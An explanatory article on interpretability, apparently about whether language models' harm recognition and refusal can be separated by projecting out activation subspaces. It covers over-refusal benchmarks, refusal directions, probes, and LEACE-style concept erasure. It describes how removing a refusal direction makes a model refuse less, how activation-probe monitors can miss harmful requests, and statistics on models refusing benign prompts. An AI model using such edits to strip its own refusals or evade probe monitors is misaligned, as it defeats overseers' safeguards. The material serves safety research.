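# Can harm recognition be separated from refusal by projecting out subspaces of a language model's activations?

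## What it means to separate harm recognition from refusal

A chat model is a language model trained to answer requests and decline dangerous ones. When it declines a dangerous request, it does at least two things. It registers internally that the request is harmful, which is called harm recognition whatever the model then does, and it turns the request down, which is called refusal. Researchers have tried to find out whether the two occupy separate parts of the model's internal state, so that an edit could remove one and leave the other in place.

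"How do I kill a Python process?" sounds like "How do I kill a person?", but it is a routine programming question about stopping a running program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They fall into ten types, including figures of speech ("kill time"), violence inside video games, and questions about historical events. It also contains 200 harmful counterparts, with the wording changed as little as possible. A good model refuses the question about the person and answers the one about the process. Since a model can refuse or answer either question, there are four cases.

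| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (killing a person) | Correct refusal | Missed refusal |
| Harmless request (killing a process) | Over-refusal | Ordinary help |

If a model refused every harmful prompt and answered every harmless one, harm and refusal would always occur together, and researchers could not tell which of the two a signal in its activations represented. The evidence for telling them apart comes from the model's mistakes, when it answers a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one. For this reason, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful and harmless prompts that models refused, and harmful and harmless prompts that they answered.

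Models that refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones are easy to find. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 protein-design prompts, a third of them benign. Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Evaluators now tend to score both kinds of mistake together. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would get the top score if only refusals of harmful requests counted.

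Scores of this kind don't show why a model made a mistake. A model that refuses the Python question may have represented it as harmful and refused for that reason, or it may have represented it as harmless and refused because the word "kill" triggered the refusal directly. Röttger and colleagues attributed over-refusal to excessive sensitivity to certain words, which is consistent with both explanations. Distinguishing between them requires examining the model's internals.

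Some refusals come from a separate filter rather than the model, so editing the model's activations does not affect them. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, and they attribute the effect more to the provider's access path than to the model's weights. Anthropic expects the classifiers around its Claude Fable 5.1 model to keep blocking some benign uses.

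### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer of the model adds its output to that vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions:

x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of all earlier tokens)

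x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (a small network) transforms the information already at the current token. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. In Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, this vector has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version.

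A direction is a vector of length 1 in this space, and the dot product of an activation with it gives the activation's component in that direction. Several directions span a subspace, the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding them. Projecting out a direction or subspace means subtracting the activation's component in it.

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If a probe can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in data it was not trained on, the activations contain information about which prompts are harmful. The model may not use that information, however. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, warns that a probe may have found something merely correlated with what the network uses, and that only an intervention on the activation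 can show whether the network uses it.

Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal vectors, which are at right angles. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to orthogonal. If the space is rotated so that one of two random unit vectors (vectors of length 1) lies along the first axis, their cosine similarity is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that other vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/*d*. A typical coordinate therefore has a size of about 1/√*d*, or 0.014 for 5,120 dimensions. Levine notes that the number of vectors that can be nearly orthogonal to one another grows exponentially with the dimension. *Toy Models of Superposition*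 (2022) proposes that networks use this to store more concepts than they have dimensions.

A low cosine between a direction for harm and a direction for refusal is weak evidence that the two are specially separated, because unrelated directions have low cosines by default. The cosine expected by chance also depends on the model's real activations, which do not spread evenly over the space. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a chance cosine of 0.012 for two unrelated directions in OLMo-3-7B, an open model. When random directions are matched to the variance of the model's real activations, 5% of the cosines exceed 0.070.

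Researchers usually find a direction by computing the difference in means, which is the average activation over one class of prompts minus the average over another. Arditi and colleagues did this with harmful and harmless prompts and obtained a refusal direction. Removing this direction makes the model refuse less, and adding it makes the model refuse more.

The choice of prompts affects whether a computed direction represents harm, refusal, or both. Suppose that harm adds a fixed vector H to an activation and that a coming refusal adds a fixed vector R. Subtracting activations for ordinary help from those for correct refusals then gives H + R. Using over-refusals instead of correct refusals gives R alone, because both groups of prompts are harmless, and using missed refusals gives H alone. Real activations are more complicated, but harm and refusal do get mixed in practice. In GPT-OSS-20B,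 a reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.977 between the harm and refusal directions at the end of the user's instruction, and calls the result close to tautological because the two directions were computed from overlapping sets of prompts.

### Two token positions

Software wraps a user's instruction in a chat template before passing it to a chat model. The template is a fixed frame with a marker before the instruction that opens the user's turn, and markers after it that close that turn and open the assistant's. Arditi and colleagues call the template tokens that follow the instruction "post-instruction tokens."

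Attention only reaches backwards, so the last token of the user's instruction is the first position where the model has the whole request available. The template tokens that follow, after which the model begins its reply, are the same for every prompt, so any difference between two prompts in the activations at the last template token must come from the earlier tokens through attention. The model continues computing over the template, but the template adds no information about the request. Zhao and colleagues looked at these two positions because they had noticed that refusal depends partly on the template tokens. They report a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token that differs from the refusal direction at the last template token.

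Reblitz-Richardson used a statistic called the participation ratio to measure how many dimensions the activations effectively fill. At the template position, they filled between 8 and 15 dimensions in each of four models. At positions inside the request, they filled more than 33 in each of the three models with a reported comparison. Random directions overlap much more when there are so few dimensions. At the template position in OLMo-3-7B, 5% of random pairs have a cosine above 0.41.

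A cosine of 0.1 is eight times the chance level for the full space but about a quarter of the level that random pairs can reach at the template token. A cosine is therefore hard to interpret without its token position and chance level.

### Four senses of "separate"

Papers on this subject use "separate" for at least four different findings. Each has its own test.

| Sense | Test |
|---|---|
| Both readable | One linear probe predicts harm and another predicts refusal, on prompts where the two come apart. |
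| Different directions | The cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction is far below 1. |
| Selective erasure | After an edit, no linear probe can recover one function, and probes for the other work as well as before. |
| Independent behaviour | After an edit removes one function, the rest of the model, without retraining, does as well as before on tasks that need the other. |

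The test for selective erasure is strict. It requires linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess would. Linear algebra provides a known way to achieve this. The test for independent behaviour needs a random control, the same edit made with a random direction of matched size, because almost any disturbance of a model's activations may impair its performance.

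Different directions do not guarantee independent behaviour. In a simple example, a model's activation has only two numbers. The first, *h*, is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The second, *r*, is 1 when the model is about to refuse and 0 otherwise. All four combinations of values occur equally often. The two axes are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. A later layer computes max(0, *h* + *r* − 1), which equals 1 only if both numbers are 1. The model answers "yes" to the question "Could this request cause harm?" whenever the result is 1.

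Projecting out refusal sets *r* to 0 and leaves *h* unchanged. A probe on *h* still separates harmful requests from harmless ones without error, and no probe can recover *r*. But the later layer now computes max(0, *h* − 1), which is 0 for every request, so the model's output is that killing a person could cause no harm. This toy model passes the first three tests in the table and fails the last.

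The later layer fails because its threshold is still set for the old sum. Retraining the layer could lower the threshold and restore the right answer, and fitting a new probe to the edited activations makes the same kind of correction. The rest of a real model can't adjust in this way, because its weights stay fixed when the activations are edited. A successful probe therefore shows that the information about harm has survived, but not whether the model can still use it.

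If two directions *u* and *v* are orthogonal, subtracting the *v* component from an activation leaves its *u* component unchanged at the point of the edit. The layers that follow are non-linear and can mix the two. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using two orthogonal directions that both affect refusal. Across 128 harmful instructions, removing either direction weakened the other in the later layers.

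"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" concludes that orthogonality is too weak a criterion and proposes a stricter one, representational independence, under which removing one direction must leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. This criterion still concerns only activations, so it does not test what the model does.

Orthogonal directions can also carry information about each other. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) shows this with a vector drawn at random from the surface of a unit sphere. Its coordinates lie along orthogonal axes, but their squares must add up to 1, so if the first coordinate is 0.9, none of the others can be larger than 0.44. Reblitz-Richardson, comparing refusal with moral judgement, also argues that a lack of geometric overlap does not settle what refusal depends on.

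### Three functions, and why the answer matters

Harm recognition and refusal share the activation space with the model's ordinary abilities, such as arithmetic, factual recall and writing, which are together called benign capability. An edit aimed at refusal could damage harm recognition, benign capability or both. Two functions are entangled when removing the subspace for one measurably changes the other.

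A model that refuses for the right reason does so because it has recognised harm, so removing harm recognition ought to disturb refusal, and this entanglement would not be a fault. The main open question is whether harm recognition and the behaviour that depends on it persist after refusal is removed.

A monitor is most useful when the model fails to refuse a harmful request, so it matters whether harm can still be read from the activations in those cases. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* screen all traffic with a probe on Claude's internal activations, which takes little compute, and pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the system, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. A probe that actually tracked refusal would miss the harmful requests that the model failed to refuse, while one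 that tracked harm could still flag them.

How to fix over-refusal depends on where it arises. If the model recognizes the Python question as harmless but still refuses, a developer could adjust the refusal step and leave harm recognition alone. If the model misclassifies the question as harmful, the same adjustment would hide the error without correcting it, and might make the model more likely to answer the question about killing a person.

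Safety edits (changes to a model's weights or activations meant to make it safer) also rely on assumptions about how harm recognition and refusal relate. *HARC* (2026), for instance, starts from the finding that harmfulness and refusal have separable directions and uses fine-tuning to link them, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

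## How linear concept erasure works

Concept erasure means editing activations so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen concept from them. Most methods come from research on bias, where the concept was gender and the vectors represented words or short biographies. The same mathematics applies when the concept is harm or refusal.

### Projecting out a direction or a subspace

For an activation *x* and a direction *w* of length 1, projecting out *w* gives

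x′ = x − (x · w) w

If *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *x* = (2, 1), their dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the projection subtracts 2*w* = (1.2, 1.6) from *x* and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The activation (5, 5) has a dot product of 7 with *w*, and subtracting 7*w* = (4.2, 5.6) also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The results are identical because the two activations differ only along *w*.

The matrix for this projection is P = I − wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The kernel of P is the set of vectors it sends to zero, here the line through *w*. Its range is the set of vectors it can produce, here the line at right angles to *w*. A projection is orthogonal if its range is at right angles to its kernel, and oblique otherwise.

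To project out a subspace, one picks perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it, then subtracts the activation's component along each. If the directions aren't perpendicular, this can give the wrong result. For example, the activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 along both (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). These directions span the whole plane, so projecting it out should give (0, 0). Subtracting both components at once gives (−1.2, −0.6) instead, because the directions overlap and the calculation subtracts the shared part twice.

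### Choosing the direction

An obvious candidate is the direction that a linear classifier uses. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method based on this idea, iterative nullspace projection ("nullspace" is another word for kernel). The method trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and projects out the classifier's weights, so that the classifier gives every activation the same score. It then trains a new classifier on the edited activations and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common class. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on vectors for the English words most strongly associated with men or women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%.

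One round of projection may not be enough to remove a concept, as a four-point dataset in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows. The points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) are labelled +1, and the points (1, 0) and (−1, −2) are labelled −1. The second coordinate minus the first equals the label, so a classifier with the weights −1 and 1 makes no mistakes. Projecting out the direction of those weights moves all four points onto a diagonal line, where the points labelled +1 are at 2.12 and −0.71, and the points labelled −1 are at 0.71 and −2.12. A new classifier with its threshold at 1 still gets three of the four right, and a second round would have to remove the only dimension left.

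*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed mean projection, which projects out the difference between the two class means. In the four-point dataset, the means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so their difference is vertical and the projection sets the second coordinate to zero. Each class then has one point at (1, 0) and one at (−1, 0), so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can tell the classes apart.

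Ravfogel and colleagues used a support vector machine, a classifier that depends mainly on the points near the boundary between the classes, whereas a mean depends on all the points. Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed gender from the word vectors with one mean projection, while the iterative method needed 10 to 15 projections. The iterative method scored better on some tests of the vectors' overall quality, but mean projection matched those scores once Haghighatkhah and colleagues added projections along random directions, so the improvement did not come from removing gender.

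The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues is a difference in means, so projecting it out is a mean projection.

### Linear guardedness

Ravfogel and colleagues defined a concept as linearly guarded if no linear classifier predicts it more accurately than always guessing the majority class. Belrose and colleagues instead use loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. In their definition, activations linearly guard a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear classifier has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. A loss is convex if the loss of an average of predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex.

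Belrose and colleagues proved that three statements are equivalent:

- The activations linearly guard the concept.
- Every class has the same mean activation.
- Every coordinate of the activations has zero covariance with the class labels.

Suppose first that the class means are equal. Because the loss is convex, replacing a classifier's predictions within each class by their average cannot raise the average loss. A linear classifier's average prediction over a class equals its prediction at the class mean. Since the means are equal, this average is the same for every class. So for every linear classifier, there is a constant prediction whose average loss is no higher.

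The proof in the other direction starts from the constant prediction with the lowest cross-entropy loss. If no linear classifier beats it, then giving a small weight to any coordinate of the activation cannot lower the loss. A small weight of the right sign would lower the loss unless the coordinate multiplied by the constant's error averaged to zero, so this average must be zero. The constant makes the same error on every example of a class, and its errors cancel out over the whole dataset, so the average is zero only if the coordinate has the same mean in every class.

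The covariance between a coordinate and the label for a class equals the share of examples in that class, multiplied by the difference between the coordinate's mean in that class and its overall mean. Since every class has some examples, the covariance is zero exactly when the two means are equal.

A linear classifier can be accurate even when both classes have the same mean. Suppose one class has the values −1, −1, −1 and 3, and the other has 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both means are 0, so the data are guarded, yet a threshold at 0 classifies six of the eight values correctly. The two outliers are so far on the wrong side that they cancel any reduction in loss from the other six values. Haghighatkhah and colleagues make the same point about mean projection: a few outliers can pull a mean away from most of its class, and the projection then works poorly as measured by classification errors.

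### The kernel condition

Now let *c* be the cross-covariance, the vector of covariances between each coordinate of the activations and the label. For two classes it is a multiple of the difference in means. In the four-point dataset, c = (0, 1). An edit that multiplies every activation by a matrix P and adds a constant vector *b* changes the cross-covariance from *c* to P*c*, because adding a constant does not affect covariance. The edited activations therefore linearly guard the concept if and only if

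P c = 0

so *c* must lie in the kernel of P. Mean projection meets this condition by construction. With more than two classes, *c* becomes a matrix with one column for each class, and P must send every column to zero. The columns add up to zero, so a concept with *k* classes takes up at most *k* − 1 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, a concept with 18 classes, from the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, and their method removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than the majority guess.

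The kernel condition also shows which concept a projection erases. Projecting out the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues at the layer and token where they computed it gives harmful and harmless prompts equal mean activations there. By the theorem, this erases the label "harmful" for linear classifiers, and erases refusal only to the extent that refusal correlates with harm.

Many matrices satisfy the condition. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Surgery* that mapping every activation to zero would guard every concept but destroy all other information. Erasure methods are therefore designed to make the smallest edit that satisfies the condition.

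### LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses the matrix P and constant *b* that minimise the average squared distance between an activation before and after the edit, among all those that guard the concept. The method has three steps.

1. **Whiten.** Subtract the mean activation μ and multiply by a matrix W, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix. The activations then vary equally in all directions, and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
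2. **Project.** In the whitened space, the cross-covariance is W*c*. Project it out orthogonally.
3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply by the inverse of W and add the mean back, which restores the original scales and correlations.

The result is a single formula, in which Q is the matrix that keeps only the component along W*c*, and W⁺ is the inverse of W (or its closest equivalent, if the activations do not vary at all in some direction):

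r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − μ)

The four-point dataset has a mean of zero, and whitening moves its points to the corners of a square. It moves (1, 2) to (0.45, 1.34). Projecting out W*c*, which is (−0.45, 0.89), leaves (0.89, 0.45), and unwhitening gives (1, 1). The table compares the results for all four points with those of mean projection.

| Activation | Label | After mean projection (orthogonal) | Squared edit | After LEACE (oblique) | Squared edit |
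|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | 4 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | 0 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | 4 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Average | | | 2 | | 1 |

Belrose and colleagues built a dataset in which the second coordinate equals the first coordinate plus the label. Mean projection, which is orthogonal, and LEACE both erase the label completely, but mean projection changes the data twice as much. It deletes the whole second coordinate, including the part that came from the first coordinate and had nothing to do with the label. LEACE rebuilds that part from the first coordinate, which is still there.

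For a concept with two classes, the formula simplifies in a way that makes the difference clearer. With S for the covariance matrix of the activations,

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀS⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀS⁻¹c]

Both methods move activations along the line through *c*, but by different distances. Mean projection sets the distance from the activation's whole component along *c*. LEACE sets it from a score that corrects for correlations between coordinates. In the four-point dataset, this score is the second coordinate minus the first, which equals the label. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that the two methods give the same edits when the activations have zero mean and their coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance. Language models' activations vary more in some directions than in others, so in practice the edits differ.

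An oblique projection can make an activation longer, which an orthogonal one never does. For instance, LEACE moves (1, 0) to (1, 1), which raises its length from 1 to 1.41. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a network, the activations of some models grew without limit. They fixed this by averaging the LEACE matrix with that of the orthogonal projection. The average still erases the concept, because both matrices send *c* to zero and so does any weighted average of them.

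### Same kernel, different range

Mean projection and LEACE have the same kernel but different ranges. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that a linear classifier refitted to the edited activations, with no penalty on the size of its weights, makes the same predictions for all projections with the same kernel. The predictions generally differ if the edited activations instead go to the rest of the model with its weights unchanged. Suppose that a later part of the model reads only the second coordinate in the four-point dataset. That coordinate is always 0 after mean projection, but after LEACE it is 1 or −1, depending on the sign of the first coordinate. A refitted classifier could get that sign from the first coordinate in either case. Holsteg and colleagues choose the range to preserve a second concept that is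 correlated with the erased one.

Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and tested a linear classifier that predicted each person's profession. The edit reduced the classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between women and men in how often it identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited representations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. So even a linear classifier can behave quite differently after it is refitted to the same edited representations.

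### The zero point

Guardedness does not determine how a model behaves after the edit. For example, Singh and colleagues note that if an edit erases the concept of toxicity, the model may no longer distinguish toxic text from other text and could produce more toxic text. The model's behavior also depends on where the edit leaves the activations. Mean projection sets the component along *w* to zero, on the assumption that zero means the concept is absent.

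Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that a component of 0 often doesn't correspond to "no refusal", because typical activations lie far from the origin. Suppose the component along the refusal direction averages 10 when a model refuses and 6 when it answers. Then "no refusal" corresponds to 6. Setting the component to 0 puts it 6 units below the average for answered prompts, which is more than the gap of 4 between the two groups. The later layers may never have received such a value in training.

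Their correction, affine concept editing, measures the component from a reference point *v₀* instead of the origin:

x′ = x − (x · w) w + (v₀ · w) w

If *v₀* is the average activation for answered prompts, the component becomes 6 for every prompt. (An "affine" function multiplies its input and then adds a constant.) LEACE also adds a constant, but it uses the mean of all the activations as its reference point, so the component would average 8 with equal numbers of refused and answered prompts.

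A linear probe cannot distinguish these choices, because the constant shifts both classes equally and their means stay equal. A refitted probe absorbs the shift into its threshold, but a frozen reader can't adjust to it. Marshall and colleagues found that plain projection made Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, produce nonsense, while the affine version left its text coherent. Such a breakdown is not evidence that refusal and general ability are entangled, since the choice of zero point may have caused it. LEACE makes the smallest edit in squared distance, but that edit does not necessarily disturb the model least. In preliminary tests by Marshall and colleagues, LEACE controlled refusal no better than their own method, and often worse.

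### What the guarantee covers

The theorem is exact, but only for the data used to fit the edit. The class means of new prompts will differ slightly from those of the fitting sample, so some linear signal can remain. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a probe trained to its optimum on the fitting sample performs at chance by construction. That result shows only that the edit was computed correctly, so evidence of erasure has to come from prompts that were not used to fit it.

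The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel et al. warn that a classifier may be unable to predict gender across all biographies but still predict it among those of nurses. In chest X-rays, He et al. used LEACE to erase whether a patient had a chest tube, and found that a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Likewise, after an edit that erases harm across all prompts, a classifier could still detect harm among the prompts that the model refuses.

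The theorem covers only linear readers. In the experiment on word vectors, a small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds, and *MANCE* (2026) notes that classes with equal means may still differ in variance, which a non-linear probe can detect. Picking the highest output of a linear layer is also a non-linear step. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, illustrate this with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. If diagonally opposite clusters share a label and all four are equally far from the centre, both classes have their mean at the centre and the data are guarded. But a classifier that picks the highest of four outputs can identify each point's quadrant, which reveals its label. In their experiments on biographies, classifiers built for this purpose needed only four to eight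 output categories to recover gender almost completely. A language model chooses each token in a similar way, by comparing scores across a vocabulary of many thousands.

The guarantee applies only at the layer and token position of the edit. Attention can bring information about harm from unedited tokens into later layers, which can then compute the concept again. An edit also changes the activations that reach every later layer. So when Belrose and colleagues want to remove a concept throughout a network, they fit their erasers one layer at a time, each on activations that already include the earlier edits.

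## When projection can separate two correlated concepts

A well-trained chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the labels "harmful" and "refused" agree on almost every prompt. A direction computed from either label therefore contains part of the other concept's direction. This happens even if the model represents harm and refusal along perpendicular directions.

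### How a comparison mixes harm and refusal

Suppose that harm adds a vector *a* to an activation and refusal adds a vector *b*:

x = base + H·a + R·b

H is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and R is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. The vectors *a* and *b* are perpendicular unit vectors. Half of the prompts are harmful. The model refuses 95% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones.

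The average activation is base + a + 0.95b for harmful prompts and base + 0.05b for harmless ones, so

harmful − harmless = a + 0.9b

Of the prompts that the model refuses, 95% are harmful, and of those that it answers, 5% are. Therefore

refused − answered = 0.9a + b

The dot product of these two differences is 1.8, and each has a squared length of 1.81, so their cosine similarity is 1.8/1.81 = 0.994, an angle of 6°. A researcher who computed only these two directions would conclude that the model represents harm and refusal identically, although *a* and *b* are at right angles.

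Reblitz-Richardson used overlapping sets of prompts and measured a cosine of 0.977 in GPT-OSS-20B, which is in the range that this kind of mixing would produce. In the same work, the cosine between the harmfulness direction at the instruction token and the refusal direction further downstream is only 0.16 in GPT-OSS.

Projecting out 0.9*a* + *b* to remove refusal also removes most of the harm signal. The gap between the harmful and harmless averages shrinks from 1.35 to 0.14. The table gives the components along *a* and *b* for each of the four cases, measured from the base.

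| Case | Share of prompts | Before | After projecting out 0.9a + b | After projecting out b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal | 47.5% | (1, 1) | (0.06, −0.05) | (1, 0) |
| Ordinary help | 47.5% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Missed refusal | 2.5% | (1, 0) | (0.55, −0.50) | (1, 0) |
| Over-refusal | 2.5% | (0, 1) | (−0.50, 0.45) | (0, 0) |

The mixed projection reduces the distance between correct refusals and ordinary help from 1.41 to 0.07. A new probe could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones if every activation exactly matched its value in the table, but real activations vary from prompt to prompt. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 in every direction, the projection lowers the accuracy of the best linear probe for harm from nearly 100% to about 66%.

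### When the two directions can be recovered

Comparing refused with answered prompts among the harmful ones alone avoids the mixing:

(base + a + b) − (base + a) = b

Projecting out *b* leaves the harmful and harmless averages a distance of 1 apart and removes only the part of the gap that came from refusal, 0.9*b*.

The calculation depends on the model's mistakes. If a model refused every harmful prompt and no harmless one, both of the simple comparisons would give *a* + *b*, and no further calculation on those activations could separate *a* from *b*. If harm and refusal add, average activations for three of the four cases are enough to find *a* and *b*. The fourth case tests that assumption, because *b* should then be the same whether it is measured among harmful prompts or harmless ones. If the two estimates differ by more than noise, the model represents refusal differently depending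 on whether the request is harmful, and projecting out a single *b* will not remove it cleanly.

Correlated concepts cause the same problem in image models. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found that the directions for "beard" and "necktie" were similar because the two often appear together in photographs of men. They added a penalty that pushes concept directions towards right angles with each other. The directions became almost perpendicular and still detected their concepts nearly as well as before, but too strong a penalty would produce directions that no longer match any concept.

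Forcing two directions apart also makes the angle between them useless as evidence that the model keeps the concepts separate, and it may not recover the right directions. In the worked example, removing the harm comparison's component along the refusal comparison leaves a multiple of *a* − 0.9*b*, which is perpendicular to 0.9*a* + *b* but 42° away from *a*.

### Erasing refusal across all prompts or within each class

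He and colleagues give a general formula for the mixing. The covariance between activations and one label equals their covariance within each class of the other label, averaged over those classes, plus a term that comes from the correlation between the labels. In the worked example, the covariance with refusal is 0.225a + 0.25b. Only 0.0475b of this comes from differences between refused and answered prompts of the same class, and the rest arises because refused prompts are mostly harmful.

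They also prove that erasing a label overall can conflict with erasing it within each class of a correlated label. Suppose an edit gives refused and answered prompts the same average activation among harmful prompts, and also among harmless ones. If the harmful and harmless averages still differ by a vector *g*, the refused and answered averages over the whole dataset differ by 0.9*g*, because 95% of refused prompts are harmful and only 5% of answered ones are. By the guardedness theorem, a linear probe can then still predict refusal. So an edit cannot linearly guard refusal both overall and among harmful and harmless prompts separately unless it also removes the linear harm signal.

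This is a problem for the test of selective erasure, which requires that no linear probe can recover refusal while probes for harm work as well as before. Projecting out *b* in the worked example removes refusal perfectly but still fails the test, because a probe that detects harm predicts refusal with 95% accuracy. An edit could pass only by leaving refusal readable among prompts of the same class. The test makes sense on prompts in which harm and refusal are uncorrelated, or when applied to the harmful and harmless prompts separately.

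In the chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, erasing the concept of a chest tube only within each diagnosis preserved much more information about collapsed lung than erasing it across all images. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of images without a tube. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). Erasing the tube across all images with LEACE reduced a linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, while a variant of LEACE that worked within each diagnosis reduced the AUROC only to 0.865. Within a diagnosis, the tube remained about equally detectable after either edit, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.767 for the strongest classifiers, which included non-linear ones.

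### Where harm recognition could survive

The guardedness theorem implies that after projecting out the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, no linear probe can detect harmfulness at that layer and token, on the data used to compute the direction. If the model still recognises harm after this edit, it must be using information from other token positions or layers, or information encoded non-linearly. Continued recognition of harm is therefore not evidence that the removed direction represented only refusal.

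In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested something close to this on four small chat models. The probe's input was the largest value that each activation coordinate reached at any token in the prompt. Directions fitted to these inputs separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.982 across 12 models. After the difference in means was projected out and a new direction was fitted, the average AUROC over the four chat models was 0.598, with two near chance at 0.516 and 0.540. An AUROC somewhat above 0.5 is compatible with the theorem, which covers only the fitting data and concerns loss rather than ranking.

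Most of this linear signal was therefore in one direction, but that direction depended on where Llorente-Saguer measured it. The harm direction from the summaries was about 73° from the one at the last template token. Projecting out the template-token direction barely affected harm detection from the summaries.

Non-linear information about a concept is harder to rule out. He et al. used LEACE to erase attributes such as smiling from representations of celebrity photographs. On new images, linear probes then had average AUROCs of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image model, while small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes preventing non-linear probes from recovering a concept as largely an open problem.

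### How nullspace removal damages correlated features

Iterative nullspace projection chooses its directions by training classifiers instead of comparing averages, but it can also mix concepts. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the concept to be removed and the main task have separate coordinates, and the concept's own coordinates are enough to predict it without error.

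A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest points. If the task coordinates also predict the concept for those points, giving these coordinates a small weight moves the points further from the boundary. The classifier's direction therefore tilts towards the task, even though this does not improve its accuracy. Projecting out the tilted direction removes part of the task information, leaves part of the concept, and mixes the two in a way that later rounds cannot undo. Each further round that removes a new direction makes the activations shorter, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in them.

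To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. They then froze these classifiers and removed the concept from the representations. A good removal method should have left their accuracy unchanged.

In an artificial dataset, the main task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length. Accuracy on the main task eventually fell to chance (50%), and it fell faster when the two labels were more strongly correlated. Results on real text were similar. When the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody", the classifier ended up guessing at random at every level of correlation except zero. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

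Stopping early was not a safe alternative. Kumar and colleagues tested the classifier at the point where task accuracy began to drop, using the artificial dataset with labels that agreed on 80% of examples. Changing only the length of a sentence changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal, so the procedure had made the classifier more dependent on length, the concept it was supposed to remove.

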